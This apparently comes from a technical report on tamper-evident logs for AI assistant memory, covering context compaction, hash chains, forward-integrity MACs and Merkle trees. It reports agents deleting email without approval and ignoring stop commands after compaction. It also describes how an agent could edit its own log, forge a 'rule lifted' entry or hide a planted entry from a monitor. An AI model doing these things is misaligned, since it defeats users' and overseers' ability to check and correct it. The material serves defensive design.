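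Summaries are the most serious of these problems for AI systems, because the code that computes the view is a language model. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until told, but it began deleting them anyway. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explained that the large inbox had triggered compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, and that the instruction was lost. Yue's messages telling the agent to stop had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to halt it. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but a test with a short history doesn't trigger compaction.

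Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later reproduced this failure in *Lost in Context Compaction*, giving an agent a similar instruction in 100 sessions. The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. The instruction survived in 25 of the summaries. The agent made unapproved deletions in two of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the harm, but an agent may still break a rule that is in its context.

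That experiment used one fairly small open model. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested larger commercial models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. The losses build up because each summary draws on the one before, and nothing restores a missing rule. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model, omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may well do better still.

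Rules like d3 seem especially vulnerable. Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions that users had given in real programming sessions. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. If so, a summary might omit d3 because an assistant can pay an invoice without it.

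With an intact log, the agent can look up whatever the summary omits. Salle and colleagues tried this by saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where it was. Task scores didn't improve, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These scores measure finished work, so they don't show whether the file helped agents keep the rules. It probably wouldn't help much with d3, because if the summary omits the rule entirely, nothing in the model's context prompts it to look.

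A better approach is to compute a separate view for rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any standing instruction into a list, and attach the list to every summary. Between 90% and 95% of the instructions survived, compared with 1% to 12% for summaries alone. In multiple-choice tests of what the assistant would do next, the share of answers that followed the instructions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The list is a kind of event-sourced view, since software can rebuild it from the user's messages. A developer would also need to handle withdrawn rules, or the assistant might keep asking about payments after the baker had told it to stop.

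In its advice to developers, OpenAI names "context distortion/poisoning" as the risk of summarising and tells them to log both the request for a summary and the result. OpenHands stores each summary as an event, with a list of the entries it replaced, so an investigator can easily compare the summary with those entries and see that d3 is missing. Software could make the same comparison before the model acts on the summary, but a program that reliably recognises a reworded rule is harder to build than one that compares hashes.

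### A keeper who edits the file

Everything so far assumes that nobody has changed the log, but event sourcing by itself does not ensure this. The program follows the rule against overwriting only by convention, and the log is usually stored in ordinary files or a database table. A keeper can open the file, delete d3, renumber the later entries and save it.

Rebuilding the view then makes the forgery more convincing. Before the rebuild, the log lacks d3 but the view still has "ask first", so someone might notice the discrepancy. Afterwards, the two match. An old snapshot might still reveal the forgery, but only if the keeper can't reach it.

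A database administrator who can block changes and deletions can usually also lift the block, as root can with Linux's append-only flag. *Limits and operations*, the documentation for one event-logging package, warns that the package's own block "is not tamper evidence".

If the keeper rewrote only d3, a strict replay in ActiveGraph would detect the change, because the program would assemble different requests from the altered entry and their hashes would no longer match the recorded ones. But the log stores those hashes beside the entries, so the keeper could also replace them, along with any later events that depended on d3, and the replay would succeed.

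The AI agent may also be the log's keeper. OpenHands runs on the user's machine by default, where the agent can execute commands and edit files. It can also edit its own event log unless the developer isolates the agent or stores the log elsewhere.

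## Hash-chained logs

Signing each entry separately exposes edits but not deletions. A hash chain exposes both because each entry's hash depends on every entry before it.

Hash chaining comes from work on dating documents. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted a service that could certify when a document existed but couldn't back-date one. A customer sends the service a hash of the document. The service returns a signed certificate containing that hash, the time, and details of the previous customer's request, including a hash that links back to earlier requests. The service later tells the customer who made the next request.

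To back-date a document to March, the service would have to fit it between two March certificates that customers already hold. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask to see the ones issued just before and after it, and then keep checking along the chain in both directions. Haber and Stornetta thought the only remaining fraud was to invent a chain of fake requests long enough to exhaust whoever was checking.

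### Chaining the seven entries

A log can link its entries in the same way. The writer computes a chain value H(i) for each entry d(i):

H(i) = hash(H(i − 1), d(i))

The first entry has no predecessor, so the writer uses a fixed starting value, such as a string of zeros. Suppose the keeper later changes d3 to "Send payments without asking me":

| Entry | Chain value | After the edit to d3 |
|---|---|---|
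| d0 | H(0) = hash(zeros, d0) | Same |
| d1 | H(1) = hash(H(0), d1) | Same |
| d2 | H(2) = hash(H(1), d2) | Same |
| d3 | H(3) = hash(H(2), d3) | Different |
| d4 | H(4) = hash(H(3), d4) | Different |
| d5 | H(5) = hash(H(4), d5) | Different |
| d6 | H(6) = hash(H(5), d6) | Different |

If the keeper leaves the old values in place, anyone who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch at d3. But the formula uses no secret, so the keeper can compute and save the four new values in a few millionths of a second, and the false log will then have a consistent chain.

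The chain therefore helps only if someone else holds the old H(6). With SHA-256, H(6) is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so the baker could print it. If the baker recomputes the chain in November and gets a different final value, something in the log has changed. The mismatch doesn't show which entry changed, because a change to any of the seven would alter H(6). If the baker had printed all seven values, they could trace the change to d3.

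The same check exposes deletions, reordering and truncation, but it covers only the entries up to the printed value. If the baker last printed H(2) in August, the keeper can rewrite everything from d3 onwards. The false addition d7, "The user has lifted the payment rule", also passes, because H(7) follows correctly from H(6).

Schneier and Kelsey suggest that two machines each record the other's latest chain value in their own logs. Anyone who wants to rewrite one log unnoticed must then rewrite both.

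A harmless software update can also break a chain if it changes the order in which a program writes an entry's fields. JSON, a common data format, allows the fields in any order, but a hash depends on the exact bytes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a hash-chained log for AI agents that avoids this problem by using a stricter format with only one way to write each entry.

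Bindschaedler and colleagues' design could also make erasure easier. In a simple chain, nobody can recompute H(6) once the text of d6 is gone. Their design instead chains small records that each contain a hash of the content, and stores the content separately. An operator could then erase the content and still check the chain. However, someone might still be able to confirm a guess about a short entry, such as "The user has diabetes", by hashing the guess and comparing it with the remaining hash.

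### Keys that the machine destroys

The baker won't print a new value after every entry, so an attacker who controls the machine could rewrite any entries made after the last printout. Bellare and Yee proposed a way to protect those entries in the late 1990s. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit them with first defining the property now usually called forward integrity, which means that an attacker who takes over a machine can't alter entries made before the takeover without being detected.

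Schneier and Kelsey's scheme achieves much of this with a secret key that changes after every entry. It uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed from data and a secret key. Unlike a digital signature, a MAC can be checked only by someone who has the same key.

The exposed machine starts by choosing a random key A(0) and sending it securely to a trusted machine, which keeps it. For each entry j, the exposed machine then does the following:

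1. It derives an encryption key from A(j) and the entry's type, and encrypts the entry.
2. It computes the chain value Y(j) = hash(Y(j − 1), encrypted entry, type).
3. It computes the authentication code Z(j) = MAC(A(j), Y(j)).
4. It saves the type, the encrypted entry, Y(j) and Z(j) in the log.
5. It computes the next key, A(j + 1) = hash(A(j)), and destroys A(j) and the encryption key.

The trusted machine can compute any key by hashing A(0) the right number of times. An intruder can't compute earlier keys from a later one, because reversing the hash is computationally infeasible.

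Suppose an intruder takes over just after the machine has finished with d6 and finds A(7) but none of the earlier keys. The intruder can change d3 and recompute the chain values, which takes no key, but can't produce matching codes Z(3) to Z(6) or read the earlier entries. If the intruder arrives before the machine has destroyed A(6), d6 is exposed as well.

The intruder can still delete entries or the whole file, and can add new entries. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the machine will write whatever the intruder wants. They also write that the intruder can't create future entries, which is hard to reconcile with that limit, because the intruder has A(7) and can use it to give d7 a valid code.

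The scheme assumes the machine destroys its old keys. This is a strong assumption for an AI agent on a rented server, where the hosting company may save regular snapshots of the machine's disk or memory. A snapshot from September that contained A(3) would let someone compute every later key and rewrite everything from d3 onwards.

Forward integrity also assumes that the machine is uncompromised for some time before an attacker takes it over. An AI agent that can read the logging program's memory has access to the keys from the first entry onward. If it copies A(0), it can later forge the entire log. The scheme can protect a log from an agent that starts tampering later, but only if the agent had no access to the keys before then.

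### Truncation and delayed detection

Ma and Tsudik found two weaknesses in this scheme. One is truncation. If the intruder deletes d3 to d6, the codes on d0, d1 and d2 are still valid.

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine finishes a log by writing a special closing entry and destroying its last key, so an intruder can't cut the log short and close it again. But an assistant's memory has no natural end, so its log would normally be open and vulnerable to being cut short.

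Ma and Tsudik point out that the trusted machine could tell how many entries were missing if the log grew at a fixed rate, but they reject this as wasteful for most systems. A fixed rate might suit an assistant that writes only a few notes a week. The writer could add an entry every night, even when nothing had happened, so a log read in November with no entries after September would look suspicious.

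The other weakness is delayed detection. It affects a reviewer, such as the bakery's accountant, who checks the log while it is still on the exposed machine. The attack works like this:

1. The intruder replaces d3 and recomputes Y(3) to Y(6), but leaves the old codes Z(3) to Z(6) in place.
2. The intruder adds d7 and uses A(7) to compute a valid code, Z(7).
3. The accountant recomputes the chain values, finds them consistent, and sends only Y(7) and Z(7) to the trusted machine.
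4. The trusted machine confirms that Z(7) is correct, so the accountant accepts the whole log.

Schneier and Kelsey had reasoned that a valid code on the latest chain value authenticates every entry before it. That holds only if the machine that computed the code had not been compromised. The trusted machine detects the fraud when it receives the full log and checks every code, because codes Z(3) to Z(6) no longer match.

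The encryption, which Ma and Tsudik's description leaves out, would make the attack less useful. The intruder doesn't have the encryption key for d3, so the forged entry would normally decrypt to gibberish when the accountant tried to read it. The accountant could also prevent the attack by sending all the chain values and codes, which take up 64 bytes per entry with 256-bit hashes and codes, or 64 kilobytes for a thousand entries.

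Ma and Tsudik's own solution is to replace the separate codes with a single tag for the entire log, known as an aggregate signature or aggregate MAC. A simple version with MACs would be:

tag(j) = hash(tag(j − 1), MAC(A(j), d(j)))

After each entry, the machine overwrites the old tag and destroys the old key. To cut the log back to d2, the intruder would need tag(2), but the machine overwrote it when it added d3, and the intruder can't recompute it without the destroyed keys. The intruder can only continue from the current tag, which still covers all seven original entries, or start a new one that won't match. An old backup would again undo the protection, because it could contain both the shorter log and its valid tag.

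Ma and Tsudik prevent delayed detection of tampering by letting reviewers check the whole log themselves. In one version, the logging machine maintains two tags with different starting keys. The reviewer gets one key and a separate trusted machine keeps the other, so a dishonest reviewer can't alter the log without being caught later. Another version uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key.

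A reviewer who cares only about d3 still has to check every entry. If the machine also kept the individual codes, the reviewer could check d3 alone, but anyone could combine the first three codes into a valid tag for a shorter log. Ma and Tsudik therefore extended the scheme to make it infeasible to build a new tag from published codes. Neither version stops an intruder with the current key from adding d7 to the tag.

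### What a linear chain costs

The work of checking a chain grows in proportion to its length. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine must send the reviewer every entry from the first to the latest, even if the reviewer wants to read only one. The reviewer can check the other entries without reading them, because the hashes are computed from the encrypted text.

Rehashing every entry to check a hash chain is practical for one person's notes, since an ordinary laptop could hash a million short entries in about a second. It is much less practical for a public log with billions of entries and many readers. Those readers would instead use a tree of hashes, which needs only about 20 hashes to check one entry among a million.

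Adding an entry to a chain also takes little computation, but a busy machine may produce entries faster than the logging software can secure them. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing systems are slow and lose a lot of data under heavy load. Installing them also requires recompiling the kernel, the core of the operating system. The paper's system, Nitro, avoids this by using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems under high stress and two to ten times better in realistic use, with almost no data loss. Data loss is a security problem because checking a chain can't reveal that an entry is missing if it was never added.

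Hash chaining adds negligible overhead for AI agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, even though it also builds a hash tree and publishes summaries on a blockchain. A model call takes at least tens of thousands of times longer. The recorder detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split view in their tests, with no false alarms. Any correct implementation should do the same, so the overhead figures are more informative.

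The recorder also saves which rules the harness checked before each action and whether a human approved it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched these fields for rule checks, every result was relevant, compared with 1.3% of the results from an ordinary text search. An investigator could use the same fields to find payments that nobody had approved. But the recorder doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly say that completeness is not one of their goals.

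### SHA-256 in December 2026

All these designs depend on a sound hash function, and most new ones use SHA-256. It scrambles each block of data in 64 steps, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer steps. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) presents a practical way to find an input with a given hash for 19 and 20 steps. In *New Records in Collision Attacks on SHA-2*, Li, Liu and Wang (2024) found two inputs with the same hash for 39 steps, but they had to choose the function's starting value, which the standard fixes. According to *System Password Security* (2025), there was no practical way to find such a pair for the full function as of late 2025.

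More worryingly, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, but they ruled out the post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are designed to resist quantum computers.

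The reported weaknesses seem to affect digital signatures and key exchange rather than hashes. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Mozilla understands the advance to affect at least one widely used public-key system, a category that doesn't include SHA-256. In March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common signature algorithm. The official migration also concerns public-key systems. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) covers signatures and ways of establishing shared keys.

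There is also some indirect evidence in SHA-256's favour. One of the NIST standards that the companies ruled out, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, has versions built on SHA-256, and a serious weakness in the hash would probably have affected them. However, SLH-DSA relies mainly on the difficulty of finding an input that matches an existing hash, and much less on the difficulty of finding any two inputs with the same hash.

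An AI memory log needs a hash function with both second-preimage resistance and collision resistance. To replace an existing entry undetected, a keeper has to find a different text with the same hash. A dishonest author has an easier task because it can choose both texts. It can prepare two with the same hash, save the harmless one, and have the keeper swap in the other later. If the AI model writes its own entries, the log needs collision resistance to prevent this.

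If SHA-256 holds but a signature algorithm fails, the chain still works. The baker's printed H(6) remains a valid check, but a signed copy of H(6) proves little, since someone could have forged the signature. Schneier and Kelsey's codes don't use signatures, but the exposed machine sends A(0) to the trusted machine under public-key encryption. Someone who recorded that message and later broke the encryption would have every key. A developer starting a log now should use post-quantum algorithms for signatures and encryption, and should record which hash function the log uses so that a later program can rehash the old entries with a stronger one before SHA-256 fails.

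### Conversations that branch

The transcripts behind an assistant's memory can branch. Suppose the baker tells the assistant to ask before sending payments, then requests a draft email to Harlow Mills, dislikes it and regenerates it. The conversation now has two versions that share the first exchange, and both are genuine. Editing an old question also creates a branch.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, argue that a linear log can't represent this. That is too strong, because a log could record "the user regenerated the second answer" as one more event. But anyone who wanted to check a single version of the conversation would then have to work through all the abandoned versions as well. VCT, short for Verifiable Conversation Transcript, gives each version its own chain and combines them in three layers:

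1. Each question and its answer form one node. The node's hash covers the previous node's hash, the question, the answer, the model's settings, details of any files and the time. A regenerated answer starts a new branch from the last exchange the two versions share.
2. The software takes the final hash of each branch and combines them in a tree of hashes, which produces one value for the conversation.
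3. It combines the values for all conversations in another tree, which produces one value for the account. The user's device and the company's server both sign this value.

The device stores only the latest account value and its signatures. When the baker sends a message, the server returns the new account value and a proof that it follows from the old one. The device checks the proof before signing the new value. The company can't quietly rewrite an old exchange, because the baker's device holds the equivalent of the printed H(6) and updates it automatically. The baker's phone and laptop can also compare their signed values to find out whether the server has shown them different histories.

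The log can record that a conversation was deleted without keeping its text. When a user deletes a conversation, the server replaces its value with a hash of the old value, the time and a deletion label, and can then erase the text. A device must have the latest account value before it can delete anything, and a device that has missed a deletion must catch up before it can add anything. Otherwise, a phone might continue a conversation that a laptop had just deleted.

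Xing and colleagues tested a Python prototype on a laptop processor. They repeated each measurement 50 times and left out the time for the model, the network and the disk:

| Account | Adding, branching or deleting | Merging changes from several devices |
|---|---|---|
| At most one conversation, very short messages | about 0.3 ms | about 0.3 ms |
| 20 conversations, very short messages | 1.7–1.8 ms | 4.4 ms |
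| 100 conversations, very short messages | 6.8–7.4 ms | 18.5 ms |
| 20 conversations, about 21 KB per exchange | 8.5–9.1 ms | 58.3 ms |

Nobody would notice these delays in a conversation with a language model. The delays grow with the account partly because the prototype recomputes values that haven't changed, which a production version could avoid.

The security data took up about 21 kilobytes for 100 exchanges. That was 0.9% of the size of the text when each exchange was 21 kilobytes long, but about three times its size when the messages were tiny placeholders. Notes like d3 are closer in size to the placeholders, but the total is still trivial. Post-quantum signatures would add more. The prototype's Ed25519 signatures are 64 bytes each, while those of ML-DSA, NIST's main replacement, are at least 2,420 bytes.

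The security analysis is less settled than the measurements. Xing and colleagues aim to defend against a server that forges and deletes records, but they write in their limitations that the analysis assumes "honest-but-curious participants", meaning parties that follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should. Their proofs consider a cheating server, so this may be careless wording, but someone should resolve the apparent contradiction before a court relies on the system.

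VCT protects the transcript, but not the notes that an assistant saves from it or the text that the harness later gives the model. The assistant could still drop d3 from its memory and pay the invoice. But if the conversation still existed, the baker could use the company's signature on it to prove having given the instruction. An investigator could also search the signed conversations for evidence that the baker lifted the rule, as d7 claims. If none showed the baker doing so, d7 would look false, unless the baker had since deleted a conversation that might have.

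## Merkle-tree logs

To check d3 in a hash chain, a reader needs a hash for every later entry. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that the reader needs only a few of them. The public logs of website certificates use these trees, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) give exact rules for building them in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (IETF RFC 9162). They note that the mechanism could log any binary data, which would include an assistant's memory.

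### Building the tree over seven entries

The tree contains two kinds of hash. A leaf hash covers one entry, and an inner hash covers the two hashes below it:

leaf hash = hash(0x00, entry)

inner hash = hash(0x01, left hash, right hash)

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1, and the commas mean that the software joins the parts end to end. To decide which entries go where, the software takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the number of entries, puts that many on the left and the rest on the right, and repeats this on each side. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three split into two and one:

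```
                root
            /          \
        k                  l
      /   \              /   \
    g       h         i       \
   / \     / \       / \       \
  a   b   c   d     e   f       j
  |   |   |   |     |   |       |
  d0  d1  d2  d3    d4  d5      d6
```

The letters follow the RFC, which uses "d" for the leaf hash of d3. For example, h is hash(0x01, c, d). The root depends on all seven entries and their order. The keeper signs the root together with the number of entries and the time to produce the log head.

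If the assistant adds d7, the software computes its leaf hash, combines it with j, and then recomputes l and the root. It never needs to recompute g, h, i or k, because the parts of the tree below them are full. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a guide to building such logs, calls these hashes permanent. Each new entry adds just under two permanent hashes on average, so a keeper can store the tree itself in append-only files.

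### Why the two kinds of hash have different prefixes

If the rules left out the first byte, g would be hash(a, b), which is also the leaf hash of an entry whose text is the 64 bytes of a and b. A keeper could then present a log of four entries: the bytes of a and b, the bytes of c and d, the bytes of e and f, and d6. This log would have the same root as the real one, but d3 would not be one of its entries.

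An author could use the same gap to hide an entry. It would hash "The user has lifted the payment rule", hash some other text, and save the two hashes as one 64-byte entry. A monitor reading the log would see only gibberish. Months later, the author could reveal the sentence and present it as an ordinary entry, with hashes connecting it to the root.

A verifier that checked the proof's length against the size of the log would detect the one extra hash. The prefixes stop the attack even without that check, because the same 64 bytes produce unrelated hashes when prefixed with 0x00 and with 0x01. Laurie and colleagues write that the log needs this separation for second-preimage resistance.

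### Proving that d3 is in the log

An inclusion proof is the shortest list of hashes that lets someone compute the root from a single entry. For d3, the list is c, g and l. If the baker's phone has the log head, the keeper sends it d3 and these three hashes, and the phone computes:

1. d = hash(0x00, d3)
2. h = hash(0x01, c, d)
3. k = hash(0x01, g, h)
4. root = hash(0x01, k, l)

If the result matches the root in the log head, d3 is in the log. The RFC also works through a tree of seven entries, where the proof for d3 again consists of c, g and l. The entry's position, written in binary, determines the side on which each hash belongs. For d3 the position is 011. The digits are read from right to left, with each 1 placing the next hash from the proof on the left and each 0 placing it on the right. Entries at the uneven right-hand edge, such as d6, need an extra rule.

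If the keeper sends "Send payments without asking me" instead, the phone computes a different d. The keeper would need substitutes for c, g and l that still produce the old root, and finding them would mean breaking the hash function. But the keeper could build a new tree around the false text and send the phone a new root with a valid proof, so the phone also has to check any new root against one it already holds.

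### Proving that the log has only grown

Suppose the phone saved a log head in August, when the log had three entries. Its root was hash(0x01, g, c). In November the keeper presents a head for seven entries. A consistency proof shows that the first three entries are the same in both. Here it consists of c, d, g and l, and the phone computes:

1. old root = hash(0x01, g, c)
2. h = hash(0x01, c, d)
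3. k = hash(0x01, g, h)
4. new root = hash(0x01, k, l)

The phone compares the first result with the root it saved in August and the last with the root it has just received. Both calculations use the same g and c, which together cover d0, d1 and d2, so the keeper can't have changed those entries. The RFC's example lists the same four hashes for growth from three entries to seven. For growth from four entries to seven, the phone needs only l, because it already has k, the root of the four-entry log.

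The August head, like a printed chain value, protects only the entries it covers, so the phone should fetch and check a new head soon after each entry is added.

### How a proof for 80 million events fits in 3 KB

Each hash in an inclusion proof stands in for all the entries on one side of a split, and each split roughly halves the number of entries left. A log of n entries therefore needs at most log₂(n) hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more. Doubling the size of the log adds a single hash. With 32-byte SHA-256 hashes, the largest proofs are:

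| Entries in the log | Inclusion proof | Consistency proof |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 hashes, 96 bytes | 4 hashes, 128 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 hashes, 320 bytes | 11 hashes, 352 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 21 hashes, 672 bytes |
| 80 million | 27 hashes, 864 bytes | 28 hashes, 896 bytes |

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a nearly identical tree on 80 million events, which they produced by replaying four million log messages 20 times. They had collected the messages from 13 servers in their university department over 106 hours. The proof for a randomly chosen event averaged about 3 KB. They calculated that a hash chain would need about 800 MB, because the reader would have to receive an average of 40 million 20-byte hashes.

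Their proofs were larger than the 864 bytes in the table partly because they also contained the hashes leading to the newest event. The prototype also attached 20 bytes of search information to each hash.

The prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core. Signing a new head for every event took 83% of the time, and Crosby and Wallach gave a rate of 10,500 per second with the signing moved to other processors. These speeds are out of date because they come from a 2.4 GHz desktop processor of the 2000s, using SHA-1 hashes and 1,024-bit DSA signatures, neither of which is suitable for a new log. The system was still far faster than necessary, since the department's servers produced only about ten events per second.

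Storage was a bigger drawback, because the tree added 13.6 GB to the 14.0 GB of events. Looking up old events could also be slow. The prototype produced 8,600 proofs per second for recent events still in memory, but only 32 per second for events scattered across the disk. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* describes a later improvement that groups hashes into "tiles" and stores only the bottom row of each, which nearly halves the storage for hashes. Readers can also keep downloaded tiles and reuse them in later proofs.

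### What makes a history tamper-evident

A keeper could sign one tree in October and another in November with entry 3 altered, and each tree would be valid on its own. Crosby and Wallach therefore define a history as tamper-evident if any two heads joined by a valid consistency proof agree on every entry they share. If such a proof joins the October and November heads, and someone can prove under the October head that entry 3 is "Do not send payments without asking me first", it must be impossible to prove under the November head that entry 3 is anything else.

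Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's keeper may be dishonest from the first day. Schneier and Kelsey, whose scheme relies on changing keys, assume that the machine is trustworthy until an intruder takes it over. Crosby and Wallach's assumption fits a consumer assistant better, because the company that might want to alter the memory has stored it from the start.

Crosby and Wallach trust the party that submits an event only during submission. If that party later helps the log's keeper change the event, the log must still reveal the tampering. An assistant that saved d3 correctly in September and tries to remove it in November is in this position. But they acknowledge that a malicious party could submit garbage in the first place.

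Crosby and Wallach's definition of a tamper-evident log also requires that someone audit the log, which no data structure can ensure by itself. A keeper who knows that nobody will check a particular head can freely change the entries behind it, so every head must have some chance of being audited. They also require whoever adds an entry to pass the new head to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest.

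They suggest that auditors could save effort by checking a random sample of heads. If auditors check 10% of heads, a keeper who tampers with 50 of them has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection. Sampling works less well for the bakery, where a single false head could be enough to do harm. A keeper could use a version without d3 for one session, let the payment go through, and then return to the true version, and it would escape detection nine times out of ten. Since the proofs are small, the harness might as well check the head in every session.

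### Proving that a search missed nothing

An inclusion proof for d3 helps only if the harness knows to ask for d3. Crosby and Wallach developed a method called Merkle aggregation that lets a reader request every entry of a certain kind and check that the list is complete. Suppose the writer marks each entry as "rule" or "not a rule", and only d3 is a rule. The method then works like this:

1. The software gives each inner hash a mark too, which is "rule" if there is a rule anywhere below it. This marks d, h, k and the root. It leaves c, g and l unmarked.
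2. It includes the marks in the hashes above them, so the keeper can't change a mark without changing the root.
3. When the harness asks for all the rules, the keeper sends d3 along with c, g and l and their marks.
4. The harness computes the root as before and checks that c, g and l are all unmarked.

These are the same three hashes as in the ordinary inclusion proof, but they also prove that none of the other six entries has the mark. The write-once keyword index by Mitra, Hsu and Winslett also protects against hidden entries, but it needs storage that nobody can overwrite, while Merkle aggregation lets the keeper use an ordinary disk.

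The marks can hold other information. If each inner hash is marked with the largest payment below it, an accountant can request every payment over £1,000 and verify that the keeper left none out. For keywords, Crosby and Wallach suggest Bloom filters, which are short patterns of bits that sometimes produce a false match but never miss a real one. The developer has to choose the types of mark when creating the log, which limits what anyone can search for later.

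The method depends on correct marks. If the assistant marks d3, a rule, as a preference, an honest keeper can still produce a valid proof that the log contains no rules. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits an event marks it correctly, but a language model sorting its own notes may not do this reliably.

### Agreed deletion and tombstones

The same marks let a keeper delete old entries and prove that it deleted nothing else, which Crosby and Wallach call safe deletion. The keeper and the auditors first agree which entries the log must retain. Suppose they choose rules and payment details, so the writer marks d3 and d6 "keep". The keeper can then delete d0 and d1 and store only g in their place, because g has no "keep" mark. If the baker asks for d0, the keeper sends g, h and l with their marks, which proves that d0 wasn't marked "keep". It can't do the same for d3, because every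 hash between d3 and the root has the mark.

In one test on the four-million-event log, Crosby and Wallach simulated deleting everything except the messages from a single server. This removed 98.1% of the events and 95.1% of the hashes and marks. Building the smaller tree took 14 seconds.

Deletion also removes hashes that the keeper may need for later proofs. For instance, once d0 and d1 are gone, the keeper can't connect the first head, which covered only d0, to any later one. A reader who still holds that head has to update it before the deletion.

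The alternative is a tombstone, as in event sourcing. In the agent memory that Ouyang and Hou propose, it is a leaf that begins with "ts:" and contains the withdrawn entry's identifier and the reason. The original leaf stays in the tree, so anyone can still prove that the entry was there, and the deletion itself becomes a signed event. The two methods differ as follows:

| | Agreed deletion | Tombstone |
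|---|---|---|
| Old text | Gone | Can remain |
| Which entries it can cover | Those the agreement allows | Any |
| What the keeper can prove afterwards | The agreement allowed the deletion | The entry existed and someone withdrew it |
| Record of the reason | Only the general agreement | Yes, for each entry |

A tombstone suits the false bank details in d6, because an investigator may need to see them. Neither a tombstone nor agreed deletion is ideal for a note about the baker's illness. A tombstone alone leaves the text in the log, and agreed deletion doesn't record whether the baker asked for the note to be removed.

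A developer could both add a tombstone and erase the text, keeping only the entry's leaf hash. Ouyang and Hou's entries each contain 16 random bytes, and if the log's keeper erased those too, nobody could use the remaining hash to confirm a guess about the text.

Replacing an old leaf with a deletion marker would make an ordinary consistency proof fail after an honest deletion, because the proof requires every old leaf to stay the same. The transcript system by Xing and colleagues replaces leaves even when a user continues a conversation, so it needs its own rules for which changes are legitimate.

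A tombstone also has no effect unless the software that reads the log acts on it. In *MutMem*, Saidi (2026) tested a similar approach in a memory system that labels suspicious entries but never deletes them. Saidi planted 500 passages designed to produce wrong answers to 100 questions. When the search did not use the labels, planted passages reached the top five results for 94 questions, and the system answered 40% of the questions correctly. When the search used the labels, no planted passages reached the top five, and accuracy rose to 65%. The detector looked for several passages from one session that began with the same unusual wording, so a more careful attacker might avoid it. Still, the result suggests that a memory system can keep bad entries without using them.

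### One log head for a whole memory

To check a memory of any size, the baker's phone has to keep only the latest log head, which is a 32-byte root, the number of entries, the time and a signature. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* sets out a procedure that would work here:

1. The phone requests the keeper's newest head.
2. It checks a consistency proof from its saved head to the new one.
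3. If the proof is valid, it saves the new head in place of the old one. Otherwise it raises an alarm.
4. It accepts an entry only with a valid inclusion proof under the saved head.

Suppose the phone has a head that covers all seven entries. The two proofs then expose the following attacks:

| Attack | Inclusion proof under the saved head | Consistency proof to a new head |
|---|---|---|
| Edit of d3 | Exposes it, because the new text fails | Exposes it |
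| Deletion of d3 | Exposes it if the phone asks for entry 3 | Exposes it |
| Truncation after d2 | Exposes it if the phone asks for any of d3 to d6 | Exposes it, because the log has shrunk |
| Split view | Exposes it only to a reader whose saved head covers d3 | Doesn't expose it until readers compare heads |
| False addition of d7 | Doesn't expose it | Doesn't expose it |

A hash chain would expose the same attacks and is simpler for one person's notes. A tree is worth the added complexity for large stores, such as years of transcripts or a record of everything an agent has done. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a log of this kind for agents' actions and cites Crosby and Wallach's 3 KB proof in support.

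Trees also help with privacy. The baker could prove to an accountant that d3 is in the log by revealing d3 and three hashes, without showing the other notes. But c covers only d2, so the accountant could test guesses about the flour supplier by hashing possible versions of d2 and comparing the results with c, unless each entry also contained random bytes.

In Ouyang and Hou's design, the software checks each retrieved entry's proof against the latest root and drops any entry that fails. That is sensible for a planted instruction but dangerous for a prohibition. An intruder could change one letter of d3, and the software would then discard it and the assistant would carry on without the rule. For rules like d3, the harness should block payments until someone has investigated.

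Ouyang and Hou also assume that the computer running the agent is trustworthy and keeps the root safe. If that computer belongs to a keeper the baker doesn't trust, the baker needs a copy of the head somewhere else.

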